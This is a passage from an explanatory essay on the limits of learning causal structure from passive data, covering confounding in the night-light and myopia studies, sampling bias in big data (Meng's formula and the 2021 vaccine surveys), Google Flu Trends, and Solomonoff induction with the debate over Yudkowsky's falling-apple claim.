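# Can data analysis alone reveal the structure of the world? Correlation, experiment and the limits of learning from measurement

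## Observation, experiment and three meanings of structure

Philosophers of science, statisticians and machine-learning researchers have all asked whether data analysis alone can reveal how the world works. Some people hold that enough measurements, analysed well, will do so, and a few add that very large data sets make theory unnecessary. Others hold that investigators must also experiment, changing one thing and observing what follows. According to *An Outline of the History of Methods of Discovering Causality*, evidence for a cause may come from rough experiments or from regularities that nobody can manipulate, and early scientists and physicians relied on both. Early astronomers had only the regularities, and looked for the causes of the planets' apparent motions without supposing that anyone could alter an orbit. Astronomers can still rarely intervene in what they study, as Jin, Pasquato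 and colleagues (2024) point out in *Causal Discovery in Astrophysics*, so their field is a hard and instructive test of what measurement alone can achieve.

### One correlation, several explanations

In May 1999 a team in Philadelphia published a study of night lighting and children's eyesight. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Night Lights Linked to Babies’ Nearsightedness*, the researchers asked the parents of 479 children, aged 2 to 16, how they had lit the child's room at night before the age of two. Of the 172 children who had slept in darkness, 10% were myopic (near-sighted), compared with 34% of the 232 who had slept with a night light and 55% of the 75 who had slept with a lamp or ceiling light on. Lighting and myopia correlate in these figures, which means that someone who knows how a child slept can guess the child's eyesight more accurately.

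Light at night may disturb the growth of the eye, as earlier work on animals had suggested. But the same percentages could arise if near-sighted parents leave more lights on and also pass near-sightedness to their children. The parents' eyesight would then be a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate even though neither affects the other.

Two other teams looked into this and published their results the next year. Zadnik, Jones and colleagues (2000), in *Myopia and ambient night-time lighting*, studied 1,220 schoolchildren and found that nursery lighting was correlated with the number of myopic parents. In the companion letter, Gwiazda, Ong and colleagues studied 213 children and found that families with two myopic parents used lights at night more often, possibly because the parents needed them to see the child. But neither team reproduced the original correlation between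 night lighting and myopia in children. In the larger sample, 20.0% of the children from dark rooms were myopic, against 16.8% of those with a night light and 22.2% of those with full lighting, though the last figure is imprecise because that group had only 45 children.

Parents' eyesight, the confounder that people usually remember, does not neatly explain the Philadelphia result. If it alone had produced that result, the larger sample should have shown some trace of the correlation too, since lighting was also correlated with parental eyesight there. The confounding would also have to be very strong. The Los Angeles Times put a child's risk at 40% with a near-sighted father and 60% with two near-sighted parents. For 55% of the children in brightly lit rooms to be near-sighted at those rates, about three-quarters of them would need two near-sighted parents, even if all the others had a near-sighted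 father. One of the Philadelphia researchers told the newspaper that they had collected some data on parents' vision and that it did not change the result.

Another possible explanation is selection bias, a distortion that arises when the way cases enter the data depends on what the researchers are measuring. The Philadelphia children were patients at a hospital eye clinic, so the sample contained an unusual number of young children who were already myopic. The Philadelphia team replied that its patients might include children prone to a severe early form of myopia, on whom light could have an effect that a school sample would miss. It added that the publicity might have made parents of myopic children reluctant to admit in later surveys that they had used the lamps. The National Eye Institute wrote in *Myopia Development and Nighttime Light Exposure in Infancy* (2000) that the idea that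 night lighting affects myopia needed more supporting data before anyone could conclude that it was true. Further study of the original percentages would not have settled the question, because they are compatible with every one of these explanations.

### Herschel's distinction and passive data

In 1831 the English astronomer John Herschel gave the classic definitions of the two ways of gathering evidence. *Observations, Experiments, and Arguments for Epistemic Superiority in Scientific Methodology*, by Boyd and Matthiessen, quotes his definition of observation as "noticing facts as they occur", with no attempt to influence how often they occur. Experiment is "putting in action causes and agents over which we have control" and noticing the effects. Herschel thought the two differed more in degree than in kind, and that "passive and active observation" might be better names for them. The distinction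 has survived, though philosophers still dispute where to draw the line and whether experiment is the superior method.

All three studies of night lights were observations by Herschel's definition. The parents lit the rooms as they saw fit, and the researchers asked about it afterwards. Their questionnaires yielded passive data, which are measurements made without anyone deliberately changing the system. Star catalogues and weather station logs are also passive data.

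Whether data are observational or interventional depends on how they were produced. A statistician who downloads the results of a drug trial analyses them passively, without treating any patient, but the data still contain interventions because doctors decided who received the drug. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) argues similarly that the data in a scientific paper do not become observational because someone reads the paper instead of writing it. Its term "passive data" is broader than "observational data" and covers anything a learner takes in without acting. The text on which developers train language models contains many reports of interventions, from scientific articles to accounts of how a programmer tracked down a fault.

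Lampinen and colleagues also tested how much a learner can get from records of this kind. They trained an artificial agent only to imitate an expert working on systems of five variables. The expert first experimented by setting each variable in turn, then used what it had found to raise one of them as high as possible. The variable D did not influence the variable E in any of the training systems. The researchers then gave the agent new systems in which E depended mainly on D. The agent ran its own experiments, used the unfamiliar link and came close to the best possible score. So it had learned from records alone how to experiment. It still had to experiment on the new system, because watching without intervening was not enough in follow-up tests.

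Having interventions in its data also does not automatically help a learner. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) describes a test on artificial worlds in which two variables correlate negatively although one raises the other. Increasing the share of interventional data in a language model's training did not steadily improve its accuracy in naming the direction of the effect. The reported accuracy was 0.5 with no interventional data, 0.2 with one of the mixtures and 0.4 with only interventional data.

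Some data fall between observation and experiment. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) describes data in which interventions or shifts occurred but the analyst does not know which or where. For example, a hospital might replace a scanner halfway through a study without anyone noting the date. The data are observational, but something changed the system while they were being collected, and an analyst who can detect the change may learn from it.

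### Prediction, law and cause

"Structure" can mean at least three things, and whether data analysis can reveal it depends on which is meant. A standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) takes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, is enough to distinguish them. When the mercury in a barometer drops, a storm often follows. A fall in atmospheric pressure causes both, and the barometer itself does not cause the storm.

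Someone who has kept a log of mercury levels and storms for some years can forecast storms without ever having heard of air pressure. The log contains predictive structure, meaning regularities that let one forecast further observations of the same kind. Observations made at a different altitude are not of the same kind. A log kept at sea level might yield the rule "below 740 millimetres, expect a storm". In a village 1,000 metres up, where the mercury ordinarily stands at about 675 millimetres, that rule would forecast a storm every day. Schölkopf and colleagues make the general point that a statistical model's predictions are accurate only as long as the experimental conditions stay the same.

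A law is a compact rule that holds across situations, including ones not yet observed. The height *h* of the column in a barometer obeys one:

*h* = *p* / (*ρg*)

Here *p* is the pressure of the air, *ρ* the density of the liquid and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. The formula gives 760 millimetres for mercury at sea level and the lower figure for the mountain village, where the air pressure is lower. It also gives a column of more than ten metres for a barometer filled with water. A person who has only seen mercury barometers can work that out in advance, although no log of mercury levels at a single harbour, however long, contains that case.

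The equation does not show which variable causes the other to change. One can equally write it as *p* = *ρgh* and calculate the pressure from the height of the column, but moving the mercury does not change the weather. If someone lets a little air into the empty space at the top of the tube, the mercury drops and no storm follows. Causal structure consists of facts like this, about which variables would change if someone set another variable from outside. Papineau (1978) shows how fine the distinction can be. The barometer's fall and the condensation of water vapour both accompany the drop in pressure, and both go with rain. The rain would still have come if the barometer had not fallen, but not if the vapour had not condensed.

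Schölkopf and colleagues warn that in more complicated systems, too, a set of differential equations may correctly describe how the system changes over time and still lack causal meaning, for example because of an unobserved confounder. In their comparison of models, a statistical model predicts under fixed conditions, a causal model also predicts what happens under an intervention, and a physical model does both and offers insight into the mechanism. They answer "yes" to whether the statistical model can be learned from data and put a question mark for all the others.

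### The vocabulary of correlation and cause

Two events are correlated if they occur together more often (or, for a negative correlation, less often) than their separate probabilities would lead one to expect. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach imagined a travelling theatre company whose leading man and leading lady usually eat at the same restaurants. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the example, the food is tainted on one night in ten, and each actor then falls ill with probability 0.8. On other nights each falls ill with probability 0.1. Each actor's overall probability of illness is therefore 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17. If the two illnesses were unrelated, both actors would be ill with probability 0.17 × 0.17, or about 0.029. The actual probability is 0.073, about two and a half times as high, so the illnesses are positively correlated.

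The tainted food is the confounder, and accounting for it removes the correlation. On nights with tainted food, both actors are ill with probability 0.64, which is 0.8 × 0.8. Someone who already knows that the food was bad learns nothing about the lady from hearing that the man is ill. The two illnesses are conditionally independent, which means that neither carries information about the other once a third variable, here the food, is known. Likewise, if the pressure drops and a faulty barometer fails to register it, a storm is as likely as if the instrument had worked.

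Reichenbach turned the pattern into the principle that if two events correlate, either one causes the other or they share a common cause. If they share a common cause, the events are independent given that cause. Philosophers have proposed counterexamples, some from quantum physics, but the principle helped lead to causal discovery, the attempt to infer causes from patterns of correlation.

Taking a third variable into account can also create a correlation. Jin and colleagues describe two fair coins, tossed independently, and a bell that rings when both land heads. Among the tosses when the bell does not ring, a head on one coin guarantees a tail on the other. The bell is a collider, a common effect of two variables. Selecting cases by a collider may create a correlation that was not there before, and selection bias often arises this way. Astronomers select by a collider when they catalogue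 only the objects bright enough to see. How bright an object looks depends on both its distance and its true luminosity, so the distant objects in such a catalogue tend to be the luminous ones, even if distance and luminosity are unrelated among all objects in the sky.

An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. It is written do(*X* = *x*) to distinguish it from observing that *X* = *x*. If the leading man happens to be ill one night, the probability that the leading lady is ill too, P(lady ill | man ill), is 0.073 / 0.17, or about 0.43, because his illness is a sign of bad food. If a rival makes him ill by slipping him an emetic, the probability that she is ill, P(lady ill | do(man ill)), stays at 0.17.

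The emetic counts as an intervention because the rival's decision has nothing to do with the food. The philosopher James Woodward requires this independence of every intervention, which *The Statistical Nature of Causation* summarises as altering *X* in a way that is statistically independent of the other causes of *Y*. Boyd and Matthiessen quote him as saying that any process with the right causal characteristics qualifies, "whether or not it involves human activities".

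Experimenters usually meet Woodward's condition by random assignment. If a coin toss had decided which nurseries in Philadelphia kept a lamp on, the parents' eyesight could not have influenced the lighting, and both groups would have had roughly the same proportion of near-sighted parents. Random assignment also roughly balances every other prior cause of myopia, including causes that nobody has measured or thought of, so a difference between the groups too large to be due to chance would suggest that the lamps caused it.

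## The claim that enough data makes theory unnecessary

Random assignment takes time and money, and for many questions it is impossible. In *The End of Theory*, published in June 2008, Chris Anderson, the editor in chief of Wired magazine, argued that scientists would soon have less need for theory. He thought their traditional routine of forming a hypothesis, building a model and testing it was becoming obsolete, because measurements were now so plentiful that "correlation is enough".

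### Anderson's case and the first replies

Anderson's evidence came mostly from Google. The company ranked web pages by the links that led to them, without any theory of what makes a page good. It translated languages by comparing large collections of text, and it matched advertisements to pages in a similar way. These products worked, while scientific models, Anderson argued, have always been wrong somewhere. Newton's physics fails at the scale of atoms, and the textbook account of dominant and recessive genes is a great simplification. He said scientists put up with flawed models because a correlation on its own might be a coincidence. With petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), he argued, they could let algorithms find the patterns and stop looking for models.

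His best example from science was the biologist Craig Venter, who sequenced DNA from the ocean and the air and found thousands of unknown species. Venter knew almost nothing about how they looked or lived, but inferred that they were new species because their sequences were unlike any others in the database. Anderson also quoted Google's research director, Peter Norvig, as saying that people can increasingly succeed without models. Calude and Longo report in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (2016) that Norvig denied having said so and called it "a silly statement".

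The argument is strongest where people want a forecast or a decision and don't need an explanation. Cowls and Schroeder (2015), in *Causation, Correlation, and Big Data in Social Science Research*, point out that someone who acts on a correlation need not rule out other explanations if the action works often enough. A company that changes its search rankings and then watches what people click is in this position. But it is also running an experiment, so its success does not show that passively collected data are enough.

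Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier put forward a milder version in 2013. As *Big Data and the Little Big Bang* summarizes their book, researchers with abundant data no longer need to draw samples, because they can use every case, and they can worry less about exactness. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier also recommended correlations as "fast and cheap". People may not learn from a correlation why something is happening, but they learn that it is, and often that is enough. The psychologist James Pennebaker told Cowls and Schroeder about a finding of this kind. The frequency of small words such as "the" and "I" in university application essays was correlated with how well the students later did, and he had not picked the words in advance. The essays came only from admitted applicants, so the correlation may not hold among applicants in general.

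Critics answered Anderson within days. *The End of Theory?*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, agreed that enough data can rule out coincidence but said that coincidence was not the main problem. Its example is a correlation between eating spinach and having strong muscles. As with night lights and myopia, several explanations fit the correlation, and a larger survey would not tell them apart. Advice to eat more spinach would help if spinach builds muscle, but it might do harm if people in poor health avoid spinach because it is bad for them.

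The physicist Sean Carroll objected to the goal of replacing theory with data, because he considered understanding the main purpose of science. In *What Good is a Theory?* (2008) he recalled that Johannes Kepler had found three simple rules in Tycho Brahe's records of the planets, but that people could claim to understand the motions only once Isaac Newton's theory implied those rules and much more. He also noted that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would create about 10 petabytes of data a second and store about 15 a year. Physicists could therefore keep only about a second and a half's worth of collisions each year, and they had to decide beforehand which kinds to keep.

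*The End of Theory* (2008), a post on the blog Earning My Turns, asked where Anderson thought the algorithms came from. It argued that without constraints in the underlying statistical models, the patterns would be mere coincidences. For example, an unfamiliar DNA sequence like those Venter found is evidence of a new species only to someone who already accepts that species differ in their DNA and knows roughly by how much.

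The Princeton post and Earning My Turns seem to disagree about whether more data removes coincidences. Both can be right, because researchers can add data either by recording more cases or by measuring more variables in each case.

### More cases

A larger sample reduces random error, which comes from chance in who is sampled. The average of a random sample of *n* people typically misses the true average by about *σ*/√*n*, where *σ* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity varies from person to person. For a yes-or-no question that divides the population evenly, *σ* is 0.5, so a random sample of 400 people misses by about 2.5 percentage points and one of 40,000 by about 0.25. A larger sample does not reduce bias. If a bathroom scale reads two kilograms too high, the average will be two kilograms too high however many people are weighed.

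Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of a sample average, however the cases came to be in the sample:

error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × *σ*

Here *f* is the fraction of the population included in the data, and *ρ* is the correlation, across the whole population, between being included and the quantity of interest. If Donald Trump's supporters are slightly less willing than others to answer pollsters, *ρ* is slightly negative for the variable "will vote for Trump".

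The formula follows from a few lines of algebra. Let *R* be 1 for everyone in the data and 0 for everyone else. The sample average of a quantity *X* is the population average of *RX* divided by *f*. Subtracting the population average of *X* leaves the covariance of *R* and *X*, divided by *f*. A covariance is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of *R* is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Dividing by *f* gives the formula. It assumes only that the recorded values are correct, so it holds even when the sampling is not random.

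Meng applied it to the American presidential election of 2016. Using a large survey and the actual result, he estimated *ρ* for Trump voters at about −0.005. He then considered a data set with the answers of 1% of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, which was his rough upper guess for all the late polls put together. With *f* = 0.01, the middle term is √99, or about 9.95, and the size of the error is

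0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5 ≈ 0.025

or two and a half percentage points. A random sample does equally well with 1 / (0.005² × 99) people, which is about 400.

In an evenly divided electorate, a correlation of 0.005 arises if 1.05% of one side's voters answer and 0.95% of the other's. This small difference makes the estimate wrong by 2.5 percentage points, but someone who treated the 2.3 million answers as a random sample would report a margin of error below a tenth of a point. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". Random sampling prevents it by keeping *ρ* very close to zero. In a population of that size, its typical value would be about 0.00005, a hundredth of what Meng estimated for the Trump voters.

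Size does help when the data cover most of the population, because (1 − *f*)/*f* then approaches zero. Meng compares an administrative file covering 80% of a population with a survey that contacts 1% and gets answers from 60% of those contacted. The file gives the smaller error unless its *ρ* is more than about 26 times as large as the survey's. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier's advice to use all the data is strongest in such cases, but the data must cover well over half of the population. If *ρ* is 0.05, records on half of all American voters, about 115 million people, give an estimate no more accurate than a random sample of 400 would.

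An analyst cannot work out *ρ* from the data set, because everyone in it has *R* = 1 and the people to compare them with are missing. Meng could calculate it only because the election had revealed the true answer. Astronomers who catalogue only the brighter objects have a similar problem, but they have no equivalent of an election result to show what they missed.

### The vaccine surveys of 2021

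The COVID-19 vaccination campaign offered another rare chance to check large surveys against a known answer, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiled counts of the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared the CDC's figures for first doses among adults with three online surveys. By mid-May, a survey by Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group and Facebook, with about 250,000 responses a week, overestimated vaccination by 17 percentage points. The Census Bureau's survey, with about 75,000 responses per round, was 14 points too high. A survey by Axios and Ipsos, with only about 1,000 responses per round, was off by 4.2 points, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 rounds. By Meng's formula, the Facebook survey's estimate in April was about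 as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than ten people. The CDC's counts may have been off by several per cent, but Bradley and colleagues allowed for errors of up to 10% and still found the large surveys badly biased.

Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a list of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to people who had none. The Facebook survey reached only Facebook users, and its designers did not adjust the results for education or race. In late March, people with no more than a high-school education made up 21% of the adjusted sample but 39% of American adults, and they were less likely than college graduates to have been vaccinated. Education and race cannot be the whole explanation, because the Census Bureau adjusted for both and its estimate was still 14 points too high.

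The designers of the Facebook survey accepted that it overestimated vaccination but thought Bradley and colleagues had judged it by the wrong standard. In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) explain that they built it to detect sudden changes and to compare places, and that a constant bias cancels out of such comparisons. By their estimate, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate as accurately as the survey did on 27 March, one of its worst dates, and 15,000 to 20,000 by summer. They also objected that Meng's formula does not account for people who give wrong answers.

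The bias grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so the survey exaggerated the pace of the campaign as well as its extent. Even so, its ranking of the states agreed well with the CDC's by May, as Bradley and colleagues also found. The same responses were as informative as a random sample of fewer than ten people for one question and of many thousands for another, so how good a data set is depends on what it is used for.

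### More variables

When researchers measure more variables, they find more correlations that are coincidences. A data set with 1,000 variables contains 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. Suppose that all the variables are unrelated, and that an analyst reports every correlation so strong that chance would produce it only once in a thousand tries. The analyst will report about 500 correlations, all of them coincidences. With 10,000 variables, the number rises to about 50,000.

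These coincidences get weaker as cases are added. In a data set of 100 cases, a correlation must exceed about 0.32 to pass the analyst's significance threshold, but in a data set of a million it only has to exceed about 0.0033. The analyst can also divide the threshold by the number of pairs, which almost eliminates false alarms. The Princeton post was right that enough data can rule out chance. But with a million cases, a correlation slightly over 0.006 passes even the stricter test, and a weak confounder or a slight bias in who was recorded could easily produce one that strong. The analyst would know that the correlation wasn't due to chance, but not what caused it.

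Calude and Longo make the more ambitious argument that every sufficiently large database must contain meaningless correlations, whatever its subject. They rely on Ramsey theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how large a collection must be before some pattern in it becomes unavoidable. In any group of six people, for example, there are three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. Ann, one of the six, must know at least three of the other five or be a stranger to at least three. Suppose she knows three. If any two of them know each other, those two and Ann all know each other. If no two of them do, the three are all strangers. The same reasoning works in reverse if Ann is a stranger to three.

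By a related theorem, any long enough string of digits must contain equal digits at equal distances. The string 01100110 does not contain three such digits, but every string of nine binary digits does. Longer strings must contain longer runs of this kind, and an analyst could mistake one for a law. Coin tosses produce the same runs, so a run is no evidence of a rule behind the data. Calude and Longo call a correlation spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database. They add that almost all long strings are random, in the sense that no program can shorten them much, and conclude that most correlations in large databases are spurious.

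Their theorems are sound, but the conclusion goes beyond them. A pattern that is guaranteed to exist need not be statistically significant. In a million coin tosses, one can expect to find about 35 equally spaced tosses that all land the same way, so an analyst would need to find a much longer sequence, such as 500, to have evidence of something other than chance. Most possible strings are random, but it does not follow that most actual databases are. Star catalogues and hospital records are not drawn at random from all possible strings, and compression programs can shorten many real files because their contents are full of regularities.

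In *Using Ramsey theory to measure unavoidable spurious correlations in Big Data* (2017), Pawliuk and Waddell put the same mathematics to better use, as a baseline. They took the records of 435 members of Congress on 16 votes in 1984 and classed each pair of members as similar or dissimilar, depending on how many votes they had cast differently. In a group of that size, at least 24.8% of all trios must be uniform, with all three pairs similar or all three dissimilar. When the cut-off was five votes, 59.0% of the trios were uniform. A high figure can mean only that most pairs fall into one class, so they also calculated the figure that random classifications would give. Analysts can use Ramsey theory in this way to work out how much pattern is unavoidable in a data set, though this does not refute data mining.

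Calude and Longo's second argument, about forecasting from precedent, is harder to answer. Suppose there are two urns, and the first holds 100 numbered balls. Every second, someone picks a number at random and moves that ball to the other urn. All the balls will eventually return to the first urn, but on average this takes about 2¹⁰⁰ seconds, some three trillion times the age of the universe. A forecaster who waits for the same situation to recur will in practice never see it, even though the rule of the game is simple. The average wait grows exponentially with the number of things that can vary. Precedent works for systems that repeat quickly enough, and Calude and Longo note that by about 1200 some astronomers could reliably predict solar eclipses. For most other systems, a forecaster has to decide which differences between past and present matter, and needs more than a larger archive to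 do so.

### Google Flu Trends

In the year of Anderson's essay, Google launched a service that came close to what he recommended. The CDC's figures on visits to the doctor for flu-like illness appeared with a delay of up to two weeks, and Google wanted to fill the gap by counting searches. *Social media*, a review of outbreak surveillance, describes how Google compared each of 50 million common search queries with the CDC's figures and combined the 45 that matched best in a linear formula. Early reports put its agreement with the CDC's data at 97%, and Google extended the service to 29 countries.

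Google Flu Trends then failed twice. According to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*, it missed the first wave of the H1N1 (swine flu) pandemic in 2009, and in the winter of 2012–13 it estimated that the American flu season peaked three weeks later than it did. *Using web search queries to monitor influenza-like illness* reports that it also overestimated the height of that peak by more than 140%. Google revised the formula after each failure and stopped publishing estimates in 2015.

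Chance correlations were part of the trouble. Google had searched 50 million terms for the ones that best fitted just over 1,000 of the CDC's data points, and *Survey data and human computation for improved flu tracking* concludes that some false matches were bound to get in. If each irrelevant term had a one-in-a-million chance of matching well enough, about 50 would, which is more than the whole formula contained. Flu also normally comes in winter, so searches for other things that peak in winter may track it for years and then stop matching when an outbreak comes at another time. The 2009 pandemic began in spring, and Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, call it the first opportunity to evaluate the system outside the usual season.

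The other errors arose from people's reasons for searching, not from coincidence. People who are ill search for flu, but so do people who have read about it in the news, and many who search for flu symptoms have some other illness. When newspapers covered flu heavily, the number of searches per patient rose, and so did the estimates. The formula failed once conditions changed, just as the sea-level barometer rule fails in a mountain village.

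Researchers disagree about whether Google Flu Trends is a cautionary tale. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* calls its reputation for hubris "probably misplaced" and notes that the most cited critique followed an unusual season with much larger errors than before. *Evaluating Google, Twitter, and Wikipedia as Tools for Influenza Surveillance* cites an analysis in which neither the original formula nor the 2009 revision was reliable at city, regional or national level. Even on the more favourable view, Google Flu Trends was only a useful supplement to the CDC's reports, and Google needed those reports to build it, correct it and detect its errors.

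### Fresh data and the biomedical example

Defenders of data mining have a good answer to the problem of coincidence. A commenter on the Princeton post objected that researchers usually expose false correlations without theory, by collecting more data and controlling for other variables. The simplest method is to look for patterns in one part of the data and test them on another part that was held back. Of the 500 chance correlations among 1,000 unrelated variables, an average of only 0.5 would pass the same threshold again on new cases.

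Testing on held-out data does not correct a bias that affects the whole data set. If we split Meng's 2.3 million voters at random into two halves, the halves will typically agree to within about a tenth of a percentage point, but both will miss the truth by 2.5 points. A flu formula fitted to several winters may pass a test on another winter and still fail in a spring pandemic. A held-out test therefore establishes only predictive structure.

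Sometimes a conclusion drawn from data has to be tested by experiment. The ENCODE project, in which 440 scientists catalogued biochemical activity along the human genome, reported in 2012 that about 80% of the genome had a biochemical function. The biologist Michael White and his team then made 1,300 random DNA sequences and found that most of them would count as functional by similar criteria. ENCODE's measurements were correct, but this activity turned out to be poor evidence that a stretch of DNA does anything useful for the organism.

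Few researchers now defend Anderson's thesis as he stated it. Drawing on interviews with 26 people who worked with big data, Cowls and Schroeder judged talk of an "end of theory" exaggerated, though one interviewee told them that big data was "all about correlation". Voit (2019), in *Perspective*, describes two decades of passionate debate in biology with little agreement. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* argues that the idea survives as an unspoken ideal. It says that scientists who use machine learning seldom argue that their methods are free of theory, but they describe their work as if it were, and so hide the assumptions that went into it.

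Researchers on EXPOsOMICS, a European project with a budget of €8.7 million, study how lifetime exposure to diet, pollution and other influences is related to disease. They have no strong theory of what causes the diseases. For breast and colon cancer they began as Anderson recommends, by searching large data sets for biomarkers, measurable substances or features that correlate with an exposure or with the disease. This first step might seem to make the project a counterexample to these critics, but Canali shows in *Big Data, epistemology and causality* that the search produced too many correlations and the researchers had to narrow them down. They did this by looking for markers associated with both exposure and disease. If an exposure causes a cancer through some change in the body, a marker of that change should correlate with both the exposure and the cancer.

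This "meet-in-the-middle" method reduces the number of candidate markers, but a marker could still appear on both lists because a confounder affects it, the exposure and the disease. The researchers chose the method because they wanted to find causes. One of their studies examined chlorination by-products in drinking water, which may lead to bladder cancer. A correlation might be enough to warn people at high risk, but officials setting a limit on chlorine have to know whether less of it would mean fewer cancers.

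## How much a small set of measurements can determine

Anderson expected knowledge to come from enormous data sets. Some people hold almost the opposite view, that a good enough reasoner would need very little data and that humans waste most of the data they have. The best-known statement of this view is *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story with an argument attached. It is by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and artificial intelligence.

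### The message and the apple

In the story, people have an average IQ of 140, and one day the stars begin to flicker. About once a second, a star brightens or dims by a factor of exactly 256, and the changes are synchronized only as seen from the Earth. Astronomers record the changes as a string of bits. They find that the string nearly repeats every 16,384 bits and falls into groups of 32, so they lay it out as a grid with 512 columns and one 32-bit group per cell. When the flickering stops after a month and a half, the grid has 256 rows and contains about 4.2 million bits.

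After years of work, the physicists have two serious theories. The grid is either a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space or a cellular automaton, a pattern that develops by simple local rules. Ten years later a second grid arrives, and its first 128 bits fit small movements of the objects but look nothing like the automaton's next state. The third grid shows how the movements accelerate, and the physicists have to make major changes to their equations. The fifth looks almost exactly as they expected. They also test their theories much as careful data miners do, by showing gifted students only the first 32 rows and checking the students' models on the other 224. Up to this point, nobody has touched anything in the world the grids show.

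Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his sensory data efficiently. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame. General relativity is Einstein's theory of gravity, which replaced Newton's. Yudkowsky claims only that the machine would be directly considering the theory by then, not that three frames would establish it, and he allows that the machine might still favor Newtonian mechanics. He adds that it might even guess general relativity from the first frame, if that frame showed how a blade of grass bends.

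He accepts that finite data limits what anyone can infer. One more bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, and a bit that is uncorrelated with some quantity carries no information about it. He thinks this limit is far above what people achieve. A webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels, with 24 bits of colour per pixel, contains 7.4 million bits, and 20 well-chosen bits are enough to pick out one possibility in a million. There are therefore plenty of bits, and what a reasoner can learn depends on whether they bear on the question and on which possibilities the reasoner started with.

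### Solomonoff induction

Yudkowsky takes his limit from a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, trace it to two old principles. Epicurus advised keeping every hypothesis that is consistent with the observations, and Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simplest. Solomonoff combined them with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. For a stream of bits, the method goes like this:

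1. Treat every program that some fixed general-purpose computer could run as a hypothesis about where the stream comes from.
2. Give a program that is *ℓ* bits long a starting weight of 2^(−*ℓ*). A 10-bit program then starts with about a thousand times the weight of a 20-bit one.
3. Discard every program whose output does not begin with the bits observed so far.
4. Predict the next bit from the weights that remain. If the programs that continue with a 1 weigh three times as much as those that continue with a 0, the probability of a 1 is 3/4.

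Suppose the stream so far is a hundred 1s. A program that lists all hundred digits and then does something else has to be long, while one that prints 1s forever can be very short. The method gives the short program far more weight than the long ones, so it predicts another 1 with near certainty.

Solomonoff proved that the method's total error has a limit, however long the stream. At each bit, take the difference between the probability that the method gives and the true one, and square it. The expected sum of these squares is at most

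*K* × (ln 2) / 2

where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program for the true source. The source can involve chance, like a biased coin, as long as a program can calculate the probabilities.

When chance plays no part, the method can make only a limited number of mistakes, where a mistake means giving the bit that actually comes next a probability of one half or less. Each mistake at least halves the total weight, because programs that did not predict that bit hold at least half of it, and step 3 removes them. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below 2^(−*K*), because the true program always survives. The method can therefore make at most *K* mistakes. If the shortest program for the source is 500 bits long, the method makes at most 500 mistakes, however long the stream is.

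No computer can carry out the method exactly, because some programs run forever without printing another bit and no general procedure can identify all of them. Anyone who uses the method has to approximate it. Hutter and colleagues write that it would in some sense be the perfect universal predictor "if only it were computable".

*K* also depends on the programming language. A program of fixed length can translate one general-purpose language into another, so switching languages changes *K* by no more than that length. This difference hardly matters over an endless stream of data. It could determine the result when the data are three frames of video, since general relativity would take up only a few bits in a language that had it as a built-in command. Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, agrees that the bound depends critically on the choice of language but regards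 this as useful, because researchers can put what they already know into the language and so make fewer errors.

The bound covers only further data from the same source. Solomonoff imagines asking the system questions about algebra until its errors are small, then switching to linguistics, at which point the errors become large again. The theorem still holds, because the shortest program for a source that covers both subjects is longer, so the bound allows more total error. But someone who has seen only the algebra questions cannot tell how much more error the bound allows. Predicting a stream well also doesn't establish what would happen if someone intervened on its source, as the log of barometer readings showed.

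### What three frames can show

In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal examines Yudkowsky's sentence about the apple. titotal argues against the claim that a few frames would make Newton's law of gravity highly probable and general relativity fairly probable, which is stronger than what Yudkowsky claimed. titotal concedes that the sentence can be read in other ways, but argues that "dominant hypothesis" implies a deduction, not just an equation that somebody happened to write down.

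The essay concedes a good deal. From two frames in which the apple has turned slightly, a superintelligence could work out that the red patch is a solid object in three-dimensional space, and with a third it could begin to study acceleration. After that, further frames soon add very little. And a film of two apples falling side by side counts, if anything, against the idea that masses attract each other, because the apples do not visibly approach. Two apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. By titotal's estimate a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with 0.02 newtons, some seven billion times as much. In ten seconds, with no air at all, each apple would move about a nanometre towards the other. (titotal's own figure is ten times smaller, apparently because of a slip in dividing by the apple's mass.)

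To explain the fall by gravitational attraction, the machine would have to assume an object out of view about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in the picture. Several other explanations don't need such an object. For example, the camera could be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground could pull on everything with a constant force.

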